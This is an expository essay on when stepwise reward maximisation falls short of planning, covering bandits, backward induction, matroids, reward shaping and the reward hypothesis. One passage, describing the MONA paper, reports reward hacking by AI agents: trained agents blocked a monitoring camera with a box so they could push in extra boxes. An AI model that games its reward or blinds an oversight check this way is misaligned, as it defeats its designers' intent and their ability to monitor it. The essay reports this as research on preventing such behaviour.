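# Can an agent that maximises each step's immediate reward fail to maximise its total reward as judged from what it finally knows?

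## What is being asked, and what would count as failing?

In decision theory, an agent in a sequential decision problem makes several choices in a row, and each choice can change what the agent knows or can do next. Examples include treating one patient after another with drugs of uncertain effect and picking an article for each new visitor to a website. The agent, which can be a person, a firm or a program, collects some reward at every step and tries to maximise the total.

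An agent trying to maximise its total reward can take whichever action it expects to bring the most immediate reward, see what happens, and repeat. Computer scientists call this greedy or myopic choice. The agent can instead compare whole plans, each saying what to do in every situation that might arise, and follow the one with the highest expected total, but this takes more computation. Richard Bellman developed the standard method for finding such a plan, dynamic programming, in the 1950s.

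The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a dynamic choice problem as one in which each choice in a series seems to suit the agent's concerns but the series as a whole serves them badly. In the version considered here, the agent also learns as it goes, so at the end it can rescore every earlier step using what it now knows. The question is whether an agent that did the best thing at each step, by its own estimate at the time, can still have done less than its best overall, by its own estimate at the end.

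### A claim about changing knowledge

The twist comes from a short passage in an AI paper. Goertzel (2021), in *Patterns of Cognition*, set out to describe the algorithms of OpenCog, a software project aimed at general intelligence, as cases of a single decision process. The process is close to the textbook one from dynamic programming. It runs for $n$ stages, and each stage $t$ has four parts:

- a state $s_t$, which describes the situation at the start of the stage;
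- an action $x_t$, which the agent picks from those the state allows;
- an immediate reward $p_t(s_t, x_t)$;
- a transition $g_t(s_t, x_t)$, which fixes the next state $s_{t+1}$.

In the stochastic version, chance affects the reward and the next state, and the agent sees both only when the stage is over. It therefore has to work with expected rewards.

Under the heading "Dynamic Cognition Breaks Expected Reward Maximization", Goertzel raises two worries about this picture. One is that a sum of step rewards is a rather special goal. It suits the search for the shortest route across a map, where the route's length is the sum of the lengths of its legs, but an agent might care about its whole history in a way no such sum captures. The framework could accommodate that kind of goal if each step's reward could depend on the entire past and the possible futures, but in Goertzel's view this would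 arguably remove most of what makes the framework useful. The discussion below still treats total reward as a sum of step rewards.

The other worry, and the one relevant here, is that an action may change the agent's long-term memory. If the agent then repeated an earlier reward calculation, its new knowledge might lead it to a different answer. Goertzel concludes that in such cases "one cannot guarantee" that pursuing immediate reward step by step will maximise the overall reward, as the agent judges it at the end from everything in its memory.

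Goertzel offers no proof or worked case. Goertzel sketches a modified Bellman equation with an added term for the previous stage, admits that it has no elegant solution, and advises treating the ordinary framework as a first approximation. The next month's follow-up, *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), describes a related difficulty as "a serious limitation". If the store of knowledge changes while the system is still working through it, a simple approximate form of dynamic programming may no longer come close to the best result. The same passage adds that in many cases these changes are too small to matter. Two years later, *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) still presented the underlying scheme as correct "to a reasonable degree of approximation".

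The claim sounds plausible but is hard to assess because it combines two comparisons. It compares choosing one step at a time with choosing a whole plan at once, and it compares a step's score beforehand with its score afterwards, which can differ. "Knowledge" is also ambiguous, because Goertzel does not specify whether the agent has observed a new fact, finished a calculation, or changed its view of what counts as reward. We need to define these terms before we can say whether the claim is true.

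### Two kinds of agent and three totals

An agent's *knowledge state* at step $t$, written $K_t$, is all the information it has just before it acts. This is normally the history of its actions and observations, plus the probabilities that follow from that history. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the terms belief state and information state, and has the agent update this state by Bayes's rule after each action and reward. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) gives an example with slot machines that pay 1 or nothing. Two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, describe the agent's beliefs about a machine, and the expected payoff of a pull is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Each win adds one to $\alpha$ and each loss adds one to $\beta$. A machine that starts at (1, 1) has an expected payoff of 1/2, which rises to 2/3 after a single win because the agent's knowledge state has changed, even though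 the machine has not.

Those payoffs are *conditional expectations*. The conditional expectation of a quantity $X$, given a knowledge state $K$, is the average of $X$ over all the possibilities $\omega$ that are still open, with each one weighted by its probability according to $K$:

$$E[X \mid K] = \sum_{\omega} P(\omega \mid K)\, X(\omega)$$

Write $r_t(x)$ for the reward that action $x$ yields at step $t$. A *stepwise maximiser* takes, at every step, the action with the highest expected immediate reward:

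$$x_t = \arg\max_x E[r_t(x) \mid K_t]$$

This formula does not include later steps. *On Myopic Sensing for Multi-Channel Opportunistic Access* (2007) studies a rule of this kind for a radio user choosing among several channels. The user picks the channel most likely to be free and ignores how that choice affects future reward. The rule is stationary, meaning that it maps the same beliefs to the same action at every step. A stepwise maximiser acts the same with one step left as with a hundred, provided its beliefs and options are the same.

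A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that specifies what to do after every possible history of actions and observations. A *planner* compares policies and follows the one with the highest expected total reward over all steps. "Total reward" can mean three things, which differ only in when the scoring takes place.

The *initial expected total* is what a policy promises before the first step:

$$V(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t(x_t) \,\Big|\, K_1\right]$$

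where the actions $x_t$ are the ones that $\pi$ prescribes. The *running total* adds up the score that each step had at the moment the agent took it:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{n} E[r_t(x_t) \mid K_t]$$

And the *retrospective total* scores those same steps again with the final knowledge state, $K_{\text{end}}$, which the agent has once the last step is over:

$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{n} E[r_t(x_t) \mid K_{\text{end}}]$$

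$V$ is a single number fixed in advance, while $C$ and $F$ depend on what happens. Goertzel's claim is about $F$, the retrospective total. The running total, $C$, is a sum of the agent's estimates, not the rewards it has received. If an agent expects 5 from an action and gets 10, the action adds 5 to $C$ but 10 to $F$, as long as the agent saw the reward and remembers it.

### Two wells

A small example shows how these quantities differ. An agent draws water from one of two wells at each of three steps. Well A always gives a reward of 6. Well B is equally likely to be a well that always gives 10 or one that always gives 0, and a single draw from it reveals which. All three steps count equally.

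Problems with this structure are common in economics, where they are called bandit problems, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. *Be My Guinea Pig* reports an experiment in which two players each choose twice between a safe option and a risky one. Choosing the safe option first guarantees a return in that period but gives no information about the risky option for the second. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, Keller and Rady (2019) analyse a game in which several players watch one another experiment, and express its equilibrium in terms of three quantities. For the wells, these are the payoff of the safe choice (6), the expected current payoff of the risky choice (5), and the expected payoff per step for someone with full information (8, because they would get 10 or 6 with equal chances).

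The stepwise maximiser compares 6 with 5 and draws from A. It has learned nothing about B, so it makes the same comparison and the same choice at the second and third steps, and ends with 18.

The best policy is to try B first, stay with it if it gives 10, and switch to A if it gives nothing. The total is 30 half the time and 0 + 6 + 6 = 12 the other half, for an average of 21. Choosing A once before trying B lowers the average to 19, and waiting until the last step to try B lowers it to 17.

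An agent that knew the truth about B from the start would collect 30 in the good case and 18 in the bad one, for an average of 24.

| | B pays 10: running, retrospective | B pays 0: running, retrospective | Initial expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 18, 18 | 18, 18 | 18 |
| Try B first, then use the better well | 25, 30 | 17, 12 | 21 |
| Know the truth from the start | 30, 30 | 18, 18 | 24 |

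In the middle row, the first draw from B counts as 5 in the running total in both cases, because 5 was its expected value when the agent chose it. The retrospective total uses the actual result, 10 or 0.

The greedy rule in Goertzel's paper picks actions with probability proportional to their immediate reward, so it does not always pick the top one. At the first step, such an agent would go to A with probability 6/11 and to B with probability 5/11. If it chose this way for all three steps, its expected total would be about 18.6, slightly more than the strict stepwise maximiser gets. From here on, the greedy rule means the strict one, which is simpler to examine.

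### Three grades of failure

An average of 24 is the wrong standard for judging whether these agents have failed, because they start without knowing about B and no policy available to them could reach that average. An agent's *hindsight gap* is the amount by which its average falls short of 24. The gap is 6 for the stepwise maximiser and 3 even for an agent that follows the best available policy. It measures the reward lost by starting out ignorant, plus any lost through bad choices.

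A fairer test compares the agent's policy with others it could have followed. The agent can fail this test in weaker and stronger ways. In the weakest, there are some outcomes where another policy ranks above the agent's own, judged by what the agent finally knows. For example, the planner who tries B and finds it dry has 12, and now knows that staying at A would have given it 18. This is often bad luck, like losing a bet that was worth taking. The planner's choice was right given what it knew at the time, and it should choose the same way if it faced the same two wells again with B's payoff drawn afresh.

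The agent can fail without being unlucky. The stepwise maximiser never tries B, so it ends with the same probabilities it began with. By those probabilities, its own policy was worth 18 and the policy of trying B first was worth 21. None of its observations will reveal this, but it could have calculated both values before the first step.

The agent's failure is of a second, more serious grade if another available policy has a higher expected retrospective total. This is the average of the retrospective totals a policy could lead to, weighted by the probabilities the agent had at the start. Trying B first gives either 30 or 12, with an average of 21, while staying at A gives 18, so an agent that stays at A fails in this way. The shortfall is a defect in how the agent chooses, because it knew enough at the start to pick the better policy. A cautious agent that prefers a sure 18 to an even gamble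 between 30 and 12 is making no mistake, but its goal is then something other than the expected sum of rewards, and it needs to be judged by a different measure.

In the third grade of failure, another policy does better in every outcome. Suppose that anyone who wants to use B must first buy a permit for 1, and an agent buys the permit but then draws from A all three times. It finishes with 17 whether B is full or dry, even though it would have had 18 without the permit. It loses 1 whatever the chance that B is full, so a policy that fails in this way also fails the test of expected totals. But a policy can fail that test without failing in this way. In the original two-well example, the stepwise maximiser gets less than the planner on average, although when B is dry it gets 18 and the planner gets 12.

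Goertzel's wording requires only that a guarantee fail, and a single outcome in which the agent's final knowledge favours another policy is enough for that. At the two wells, every policy has such an outcome, including the planner's. Any agent that tries B will sometimes find it dry and see that it should have stayed at A. An agent that never tries B ends up with 18 when, by its own final probabilities, it passed up a policy worth 21. So the claim is true, but in this form it is no special objection to choosing step by step. It would be one only if changing knowledge led stepwise maximisers into the second or third grade of failure. The two wells do contain a failure of the second grade, a loss of 3 on average, but the agent that suffers it draws from A three times and never changes its beliefs.

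## When is choosing the best next step enough if nothing is learned?

The stepwise maximiser at the two wells lost 3 on average because it put no value on finding out about B. An agent that knows every reward and every consequence in advance has nothing to find out, but it can lose in a similar way. Its final knowledge state holds the same probabilities as its first, so re-scoring the steps at the end changes nothing. For any policy, the initial expected total, the running total and the retrospective total are equal. If such an agent still ends with less than it could have had, it is because it ignored later steps.

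### Working backwards from the last step

Suppose an agent has two steps. On the first, it can take a reward of 5, which leaves 0 for the second step, or a reward of 3, which leaves 10. The stepwise maximiser compares only the immediate rewards, so it takes the 5 and finishes with a total of 5. A planner takes the 3 and finishes with 13. None of these rewards depends on chance, and the stepwise maximiser could have calculated the shortfall of 8 before it moved.

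The planner's method is *backward induction*. It starts at the last step, where there is no future to ignore, and works out the best reward available from each situation the agent might be in. It then moves back one step and adds those values to the immediate rewards. In the notation that Goertzel uses, where $p_t$ is the immediate reward and $g_t$ gives the next state, the rule is

$$f_t(s_t) = \max_{x_t} \{\, p_t(s_t, x_t) + f_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \,\}, \qquad s_{t+1} = g_t(s_t, x_t)$$

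with $f_n(s_n) = \max_{x_n} p_n(s_n, x_n)$ at the final step. This is the Bellman equation, and $f_t(s_t)$ is the best total the agent can still collect from step $t$ onwards. In the example, $f_2$ is 0 after taking the 5 and 10 after taking the 3, so $f_1 = \max\{5 + 0,\; 3 + 10\} = 13$. When chance affects the next state, the expected value of $f_{t+1}$ takes its place.

Backward induction also takes much less computation than checking every sequence of actions. With 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ sequences. If the agent can only be in one of 100 states at any step, backward induction needs about 20,000 evaluations.

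The stepwise maximiser uses the same equation without the second term. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-sighted AI agents, gives the example of a button that brings a reward of 1 in the current episode and a penalty of 10 in the next. If each episode is one step in a run of ten, the stepwise maximiser presses the button every time and collects ten rewards and nine penalties, for a total of −80. Never pressing gives 0. The planner presses only at the last step, where the penalty would fall after the end, and finishes with 1. The stepwise maximiser's loss has no upper limit, because the penalty could be any size and the agent can repeat the mistake.

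Looking a little further ahead can lower an agent's total reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training AI systems, gives a three-step problem in which one path has rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other has rewards of −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead compares 1 with −1, takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. Looking all the way to the end can never do worse than looking part of the way.

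### When the best next step is enough

By the Bellman equation, choosing the action with the highest immediate reward is enough at a given step if every action leaves the same best future total. In that case $f_{t+1}$ adds the same amount to every option, so the action with the highest immediate reward also gives the highest total. For example, a baker who decides each morning how many loaves to bake and gives away the leftovers each night can treat each day separately, unless customers who find the shelves empty stay away for a week.

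This condition can fail slightly without causing much loss. If the choice of action never changes the best future total by more than $\varepsilon$, the stepwise maximiser loses at most $\varepsilon$ at each step before the last, and so at most $(n-1)\varepsilon$ over $n$ steps. In the two-step example, $\varepsilon$ is 10, but the actual loss is 8 because the wrong action gives 2 more immediate reward.

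Choosing the best next step can also be optimal when one step rules out others. Suppose an engineer has to connect several towns by cable as cheaply as possible and knows the cost of every link. The greedy method repeatedly adds the cheapest remaining link, skipping any between towns that are already connected, directly or through other towns. With four towns and links A–B at 1, B–C at 2, A–C at 3, C–D at 4 and B–D at 5, the engineer builds A–B and B–C, skips A–C because B already connects A and C, and builds C–D, for a total cost of 7. Joseph Kruskal proved in 1956 that this method always finds the cheapest network, called a minimum spanning tree.

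The explanation comes from a structure called a *matroid*. A matroid consists of a set of items and a list of which combinations of them are "independent", meaning permitted. The empty combination is independent, and two more conditions hold:

- Any part of an independent combination is also independent.
- If one independent combination has fewer items than another, it can take in some item from the larger one and remain independent.

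For the cable network, the independent combinations are the sets of links without a loop. The first condition holds because removing a link never creates a loop. The second also holds. A set of $k$ links without a loop groups $n$ towns into $n - k$ separate clusters, so a larger loop-free set leaves fewer clusters. At least one of its links must therefore join two clusters that the smaller set keeps apart, and that link can be added to the smaller set without creating a loop.

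The second condition, the *exchange property*, ensures that no rival independent combination can beat the greedy method's choices. Suppose each item has a value, and both the greedy method's items and the rival's are listed from most to least valuable. If the rival's fourth item were worth more than the greedy method's fourth, then all of the rival's first four would be. By the exchange property, one of those four could join the greedy method's first three, so the greedy method would have picked that item instead of its own fourth. The same argument works for every place in the list, so the rival can't have a more valuable item in any place.

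Richard Rado proved in 1957 that greedy choice finds the most valuable independent combination in any matroid. Jack Edmonds developed the theory in *Matroids and the Greedy Algorithm* (1971). Conversely, if the first condition holds but the exchange property fails, greedy choice misses the most valuable independent combination for some assignment of values to the items.

The standard example of greedy choice failing is packing a bag that holds 10 kg, given one 6 kg item worth 10 and two 5 kg items worth 9 each. Greedy choice takes the 6 kg item and then has no room for another, while the two 5 kg items together are worth 18. The exchange property fails because neither 5 kg item can be added to the bag that holds the 6 kg item. Ranking items by value per kilogram solves this problem but fails on others. Given a 1 kg item worth 2 and a 10 kg item worth 10, that rule packs the small item and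 then has no room for the large one.

### Diminishing returns

Many problems lack the exchange property but have diminishing returns, and in these the greedy method always achieves at least a fixed share of the best total. Suppose a health service can open clinics at two of three sites. The northern site would serve 60 households, and the southern site would serve 60 others. The central site would serve 70, including 30 from each of those groups and 10 that neither of the other sites could reach. The greedy method opens the central clinic first because it serves the most households. Either of the other clinics then adds only 30, for a total of 100, while the northern and southern clinics together would have served 120.

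A set of choices $S$ has worth $w(S)$. Returns diminish if an item never adds more worth to a set than to a smaller set contained in it. In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher studied choosing $k$ items when returns diminish, the empty set is worth 0, and an extra item never reduces the total. They proved that greedy choice always obtains at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible worth.

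The proof compares the greedy set after $i$ choices, $S_i$, with the best set of $k$ items, $O$. Adding all of $O$ to $S_i$ would bring the worth up to at least $w(O)$. Because returns diminish, the items of $O$ would together add no more than the sum of what each would add to $S_i$ by itself. There are only $k$ of them, so at least one must close $1/k$ of the remaining gap or more. The greedy method picks the item that adds most, so its next choice does at least as well:

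$$w(O) - w(S_{i+1}) \;\le\; \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)\bigl(w(O) - w(S_i)\bigr)$$

After $k$ choices the gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of $w(O)$, and that fraction is never more than $1/e$, about 37%. With two clinics, greedy choice is guaranteed to reach at least 75% of $w(O)$, or 90 of the 120 households, and it reached 100.

The agent taking 5 instead of 3 gets only 5/13 of the best total, about 38%. That does not contradict the theorem, because the returns there do not diminish. Taking the 3 is what makes the 10 available, so the first choice raises the value of the second. Stepwise choice is most dangerous in problems like this, where an early sacrifice opens up a later gain. (A related guarantee covers some problems in which the steps also reveal information.)

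### Putting the future into the step reward

Instead of changing how the agent chooses, a designer could change the reward it maximises. The simplest way is to score each action by the best total still reachable after it:

$$q_t(s_t, x_t) = p_t(s_t, x_t) + f_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$$

In the two-step example, taking the 5 now scores 5 and taking the 3 scores 13. An agent that picks the highest score at each step takes the 3 and then the 10. It maximises the same quantity that the Bellman equation does, so it always acts as the planner would.

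Goertzel applies the same idea to goals that depend on a whole history. One could define an action's immediate reward as the "maximum achievable degree" of the goal once the system has taken that action. When chance is involved, this has to mean the highest expected degree the system can achieve, because judging actions by their best possible outcome would rank a 1% chance of 100 above a certain 50.

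The drawback is that someone has to solve the whole problem to work out the rewards. The agent can be short-sighted only because the rewards already reflect that planning. A chess program with a perfect evaluation of every position would need to look only one move ahead, but finding that evaluation is the hard part of chess.

It also means little that some step reward would make stepwise choice work. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that every sequence of actions fits some short-sighted utility function. For example, the reward can be 1 for the action the planner would take and 0 for every other action.

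The new scores also no longer add up to the total. In the example, their sum is 13 + 10 = 23 because the final 10 counts twice. An agent that added up such scores would have a reason to delay, since it could count the same future reward again at every step. *Potential-based shaping* avoids this problem.

### Shaping with a potential

A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, as a rough measure of how promising the state is. The designer adds the change in potential to the reward of each step, so that moving from $s$ to $s'$ brings an extra

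$$F(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

(If later rewards count for less, a discount factor multiplies $\Phi(s')$.) Over a whole run, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the potential of the final state minus that of the first. If the final state always has potential 0, every policy's total changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_1)$, so the policies' ranking doesn't change.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding rewards of this form never changes which policies are best, and that no other form of added reward guarantees this in every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result by describing all changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies.

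*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's 2016 seminar presentation of the 1999 paper, gives an example of what happens without the cancellation. A bicycle loses 1 for every move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle can collect reward for ever by going back and forth without reaching the goal. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported a real case in which their simulated cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. A potential that rises by 3 with each move forward also falls by 3 with each move back, so a round trip loses 2, as it did originally.

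Shaping with just any potential leaves the planner's best policy alone, but it does not necessarily help a stepwise maximiser. What does is setting the potential equal to the best total still obtainable, $\Phi = f$. The shaped reward of an action is then

$$p_t(s_t, x_t) + f_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - f_t(s_t)$$

By the Bellman equation, the shaped reward is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. In the two-step example, the potential is 13 at the start, 0 after taking the 5, and 10 after taking the 3. Taking the 5 gives a shaped reward of 5 + 0 − 13 = −8, and taking the 3 gives 3 + 10 − 13 = 0. The −8 is the total reward lost by taking the 5 instead of the 3, counted only once.

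Computing this potential takes as much work as solving the original problem, but an estimate can be enough. In the example, the stepwise maximiser chooses correctly with any potential that is more than 2 points higher for the state after the 3 than for the state after the 5. Klassen describes an experiment by Ng and colleagues on a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random one. Without solving the grid, they estimated the remaining reward as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight moves away had a potential of −10.

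Farquhar and colleagues use a similar idea to train AI agents, but they aim to limit the agent's foresight. They want to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well in a way its designers would not want, especially when this takes several steps to set up. Under their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), the agent maximises only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps later. If that estimate equals the optimal future value, the agent's policy is optimal, for the same reason as above. In one experiment, an agent pushed boxes into a hole on a small grid, typically 4 × 4. It received 1 for each box and lost 0.01 per step, for up to 50 steps. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in, so the designers intended the agent to push in only one. Their own scoring, which the agent did not see, gave 1 for the first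 box and −1 for each further box. Agents that optimised over a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. The agent that optimised one step at a time, with accurate approval, pushed in one box as intended, so it earned less of the reward it could observe, as the method was meant to ensure. This protection depends on the source of the approval, and reward hacking returned in another experiment when the researchers based approval on simulated outcomes.

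### Which goals have a total?

All of this assumes that the agent's goal is a sum of step rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that every goal can take this form, an idea known as the *reward hypothesis*. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles in which chance decides which history comes about. The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

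1. *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
3. *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it still does when the same chance of some third outcome C dilutes both.
4. *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
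5. *Temporal indifference*: adding the same step to the front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard axioms of expected utility. These alone are enough to express utility as a sum of rewards. If $u$ is the utility of a history, each step's reward can be the amount by which that step changes $u$, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But this reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

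The fifth axiom removes that dependence. Bowling and colleagues proved that all five hold if and only if there is a reward $r$, which depends only on the current step, and a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 such that

$$u(\text{step, then rest}) = r(\text{step}) + \gamma(\text{step})\, u(\text{rest})$$

When $\gamma$ is always 1, this is the plain sum of rewards, and the axiom has a simple meaning. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone gets a wonderful holiday or a dull one, and an hour in a queue has to come before one of the two. A person whose goal is a plain sum does not mind which holiday the queue precedes, because the hour lowers the total by the same amount either way. Someone who finds queueing worse when a wonderful holiday is waiting has a goal that is not a plain sum.

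Some ordinary goals fail these tests. If an agent wants its second action to be the opposite of its first, the value of the second action depends on the first, so a reward based on the current step alone can't capture the goal. Adding the first action to the description of the state solves this. A limit on an average is harder to handle. Suppose a firm wants the highest expected profit, provided that its expected emissions stay under a cap. It prefers a clean plan A to a more profitable plan B that breaks the cap. If a coin toss might replace either plan with a very clean plan C, both gambles could meet the cap, and the firm would then prefer the gamble containing B. This violates independence, so even a sum of history-dependent rewards can't represent the firm's goal.

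The theorem is this general only if the weight $\gamma$ can vary between steps. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of a walker on three parallel cliff paths who can jump down but not climb up. The walker's preferences look sensible, but no reward that depends only on the current path and action can represent them when summed with a fixed discount factor.

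### When every step is better but the end is worse

Of the axioms, transitivity is the one whose failure most undermines the idea of a total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar each time to swap for the preferred one. Starting with C and $100, Alex trades for B, then A, then C again. Alex wants each trade and learns nothing along the way, but ends up with the same computer and $97.

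*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) presents a more troubling case, because its preferences are easy to understand. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting. Each turn pays him $10,000 and adds too little current for him to feel the difference, but he can never go back permanently to a lower setting. So each week he prefers to turn the dial once more. After 1,000 turns he has $10 million and is in agony, and he would rather be at 0 without the money.

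If each setting $s$ had a total, $u(s)$, his weekly preferences would require $u(1) > u(0)$, $u(2) > u(1)$ and so on, which together make $u(1000)$ greater than $u(0)$. His preference for the start over the end requires the opposite. No set of numbers can satisfy both requirements, so there is no total for his steps to fall short of. A planner with these preferences would have no best setting to choose either, because for every setting there is another it would prefer.

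Quinn accepted that the self-torturer's preferences are intransitive, and that rationality sometimes requires sticking to a reasonable stopping point chosen in advance, even when one more turn looks better. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that he has a project, living without pain, whose success does not depend on any particular moment. This project permits him to stop at some point even though the next turn, taken alone, is the better choice. In a 2023 reply summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Chrisoula Andreou lets the agent judge some outcomes in a preference loop acceptable and others unacceptable. Rationality can then require him to avoid the unacceptable ones, even though he cannot rank all the settings from best to worst.

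Another reply is that not every turn is an improvement. In *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson compares the puzzle to the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain of sand from a heap cannot always leave a heap, even though it seems to, because then a few grains would be a heap. Elson argues that, similarly, $10,000 cannot outweigh the extra pain at every setting.

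Elson also discusses a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path. In the precise version, the cairn needs exactly 15 stones and is worth 200 units. Moving each stone takes half an hour, which the shepherd could have spent watching television worth 4 units, and there are ten hours until dark. The best plan is to watch television for two and a half hours and then start, for a gain of 200 − 60 = 140. A stepwise maximiser would never start, because television gives an immediate reward and a single stone gives none, but backward induction solves that. If it is vague how many stones make a cairn, foresight alone no longer seems enough. One stone fewer never appears to matter, so there always seems to be a reason to wait. Elson answers that at some point the judgement that one stone fewer doesn't matter must be false, even if nobody can say where.

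Elson illustrates the self-torturer's position by modelling the value of the money as 5 times the setting and the badness of the pain as roughly 1.333 raised to the power of the setting. The net value then rises until setting 10, falls after that, and is negative from setting 16 onwards. A stepwise maximiser who knew these values would stop at 10, which is also the best place to stop overall. If Elson is right, the man has a total to maximise, and he goes wrong by misjudging at least one step. This seems the most plausible reply for anyone who thinks pain and money can be weighed against each other, but it gives the man little practical help. Near the best stopping point the gains and losses are almost equal, so he may be unable to tell which turn he should refuse first.

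## Can later knowledge by itself show that earlier steps were wrong?

The agents in the last section had nothing to learn, so re-scoring their steps at the end changed nothing. At the two wells, re-scoring can change a lot, because a draw from B that the agent scored at 5 turns out to be worth 10 or 0. Goertzel worries that re-scoring could turn a good series of steps into a bad one, and in a single run it can. But on average, re-scoring doesn't change any policy's total, as long as the agent learns by conditioning and keeps the same standard of reward.

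### The three totals agree on average

The proof uses the *law of iterated expectations*. If an agent averages the estimates it might hold later, weighting each by its present probability, it gets its present estimate. To see why, suppose the agent will end up in one of several knowledge states $K'$, each of which leaves some possibilities $\omega$ open. Its estimate of a quantity $X$ in state $K'$ weights each open possibility by $P(\omega)/P(K')$, so

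$$\sum_{K'} P(K')\, E[X \mid K'] = \sum_{K'} P(K') \sum_{\omega \in K'} \frac{P(\omega)}{P(K')}\, X(\omega) = \sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\, X(\omega) = E[X]$$

The factors $P(K')$ cancel, and every possibility counts once, with its original weight. The later estimate for a draw from B is 10 half the time and 0 half the time, which averages to the original 5.

Now fix a policy and take the reward of any one step, $r_t(x_t)$. The law applies to the knowledge state in which the agent took the step, and it applies equally to the final one:

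$$E\big[E[r_t(x_t) \mid K_t]\big] = E[r_t(x_t)] = E\big[E[r_t(x_t) \mid K_{\text{end}}]\big]$$

Adding up the steps gives the running total $C$ on the left, the initial expected total $V$ in the middle and the retrospective total $F$ on the right:

$$E[C] = V(\pi) = E[F]$$

The policy of trying B first has a running total of 25 or 17 and a retrospective total of 30 or 12. Both pairs average 21, which was also the policy's expected total before the first step.

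Since the three averages agree for every policy, they rank policies in the same order. The policy that is best at the start therefore has the highest expected retrospective total. If a stepwise maximiser does worse than another policy by that measure, it was already doing worse by the probabilities it had before its first step. The intuition, which Liang (2022) gives in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, is that an agent that expects more information to move its beliefs in a particular direction should have moved them already.

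The identity depends on several assumptions. The reward function must be the same at the end as at the start, because otherwise $C$ and $F$ measure different things. The agent must also learn by conditioning, which can fail if it forgets something or encounters something unforeseen.

These averages use the agent's own probabilities. Suppose B is really dry nine times out of ten, but the agent thinks the chances are even. Someone who knew this would expect the policy of trying B first to have a running total of 17.8 but a retrospective total of only 13.8, a shortfall the agent cannot foresee.

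A less obvious assumption is that the agent learns from its actions only by observing their results. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, discuss agents for which this fails. In one example, a parasite makes people fond of cats, and the agent has to decide whether to pet a kitten. Suppose the agent puts its chance of having the parasite at 10%, and thinks that 90% of carriers would pet the kitten but only 30% of other people. After it pets the kitten, Bayes's rule puts the chance at 25%. An agent that plans to pet the kitten can therefore predict which way its belief will move. If it had skipped a visit to the doctor the day before, it could predict that this step would look worse afterwards. One of the decision theories in the paper avoids the predictable shift by having the agent condition on its whole policy from the start,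 but then each policy has its own starting probabilities. From here on, actions count as evidence only through their observed results.

### How much a change of mind proves

The identity barely constrains a single run. Liang's notes include a converse to the law, which is that any spread of later beliefs that averages to the present one can come from some source of information. So an agent that is 95% sure of its plan may finish certain that the plan was wrong, but it can't expect this to happen often. The chance that it ends up thinking the plan is at least 50% likely to be wrong is at most 10%, because a higher chance would push its average later doubt above 5%.

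An agent that compares what it did with whatever looks best now will also find fault with itself on average, even if it followed the best policy it had. This happens because, as Guha (2026) points out in *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization*, the expected value of a fixed choice stays the same on average as information comes in, while the value of the best available choice tends to rise. Before anyone tries B, the better-looking well is A, at 6 per step. After one draw from B, the better well is worth 10 or 6 per step, for an average of 8. Trying B first falls short of the better well by 0 when B is full and by 6 when it is dry, an average of 3, and no other policy has a smaller average shortfall.

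### Learning that leaves stepwise choice alone

The identity also implies that choosing the best next step is optimal, even though the agent learns, if no other policy can reach situations with better options and rewards or more useful knowledge. A policy's initial expected total is the sum of the terms $E\big[E[r_t(x_t) \mid K_t]\big]$. The stepwise maximiser picks the action that maximises the inner expectation in every knowledge state it reaches, so another policy can achieve a higher expected total only by reaching better situations.

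Now suppose that the agent's actions affect neither its later rewards and options nor its later observations. Then, at each step, every policy faces the same situations with the same probabilities, and no policy can get more from step $t$ than

$$E\Big[\max_x E[r_t(x) \mid K_t]\Big]$$

The stepwise maximiser gets exactly this much at every step, so no policy has a higher expected total.

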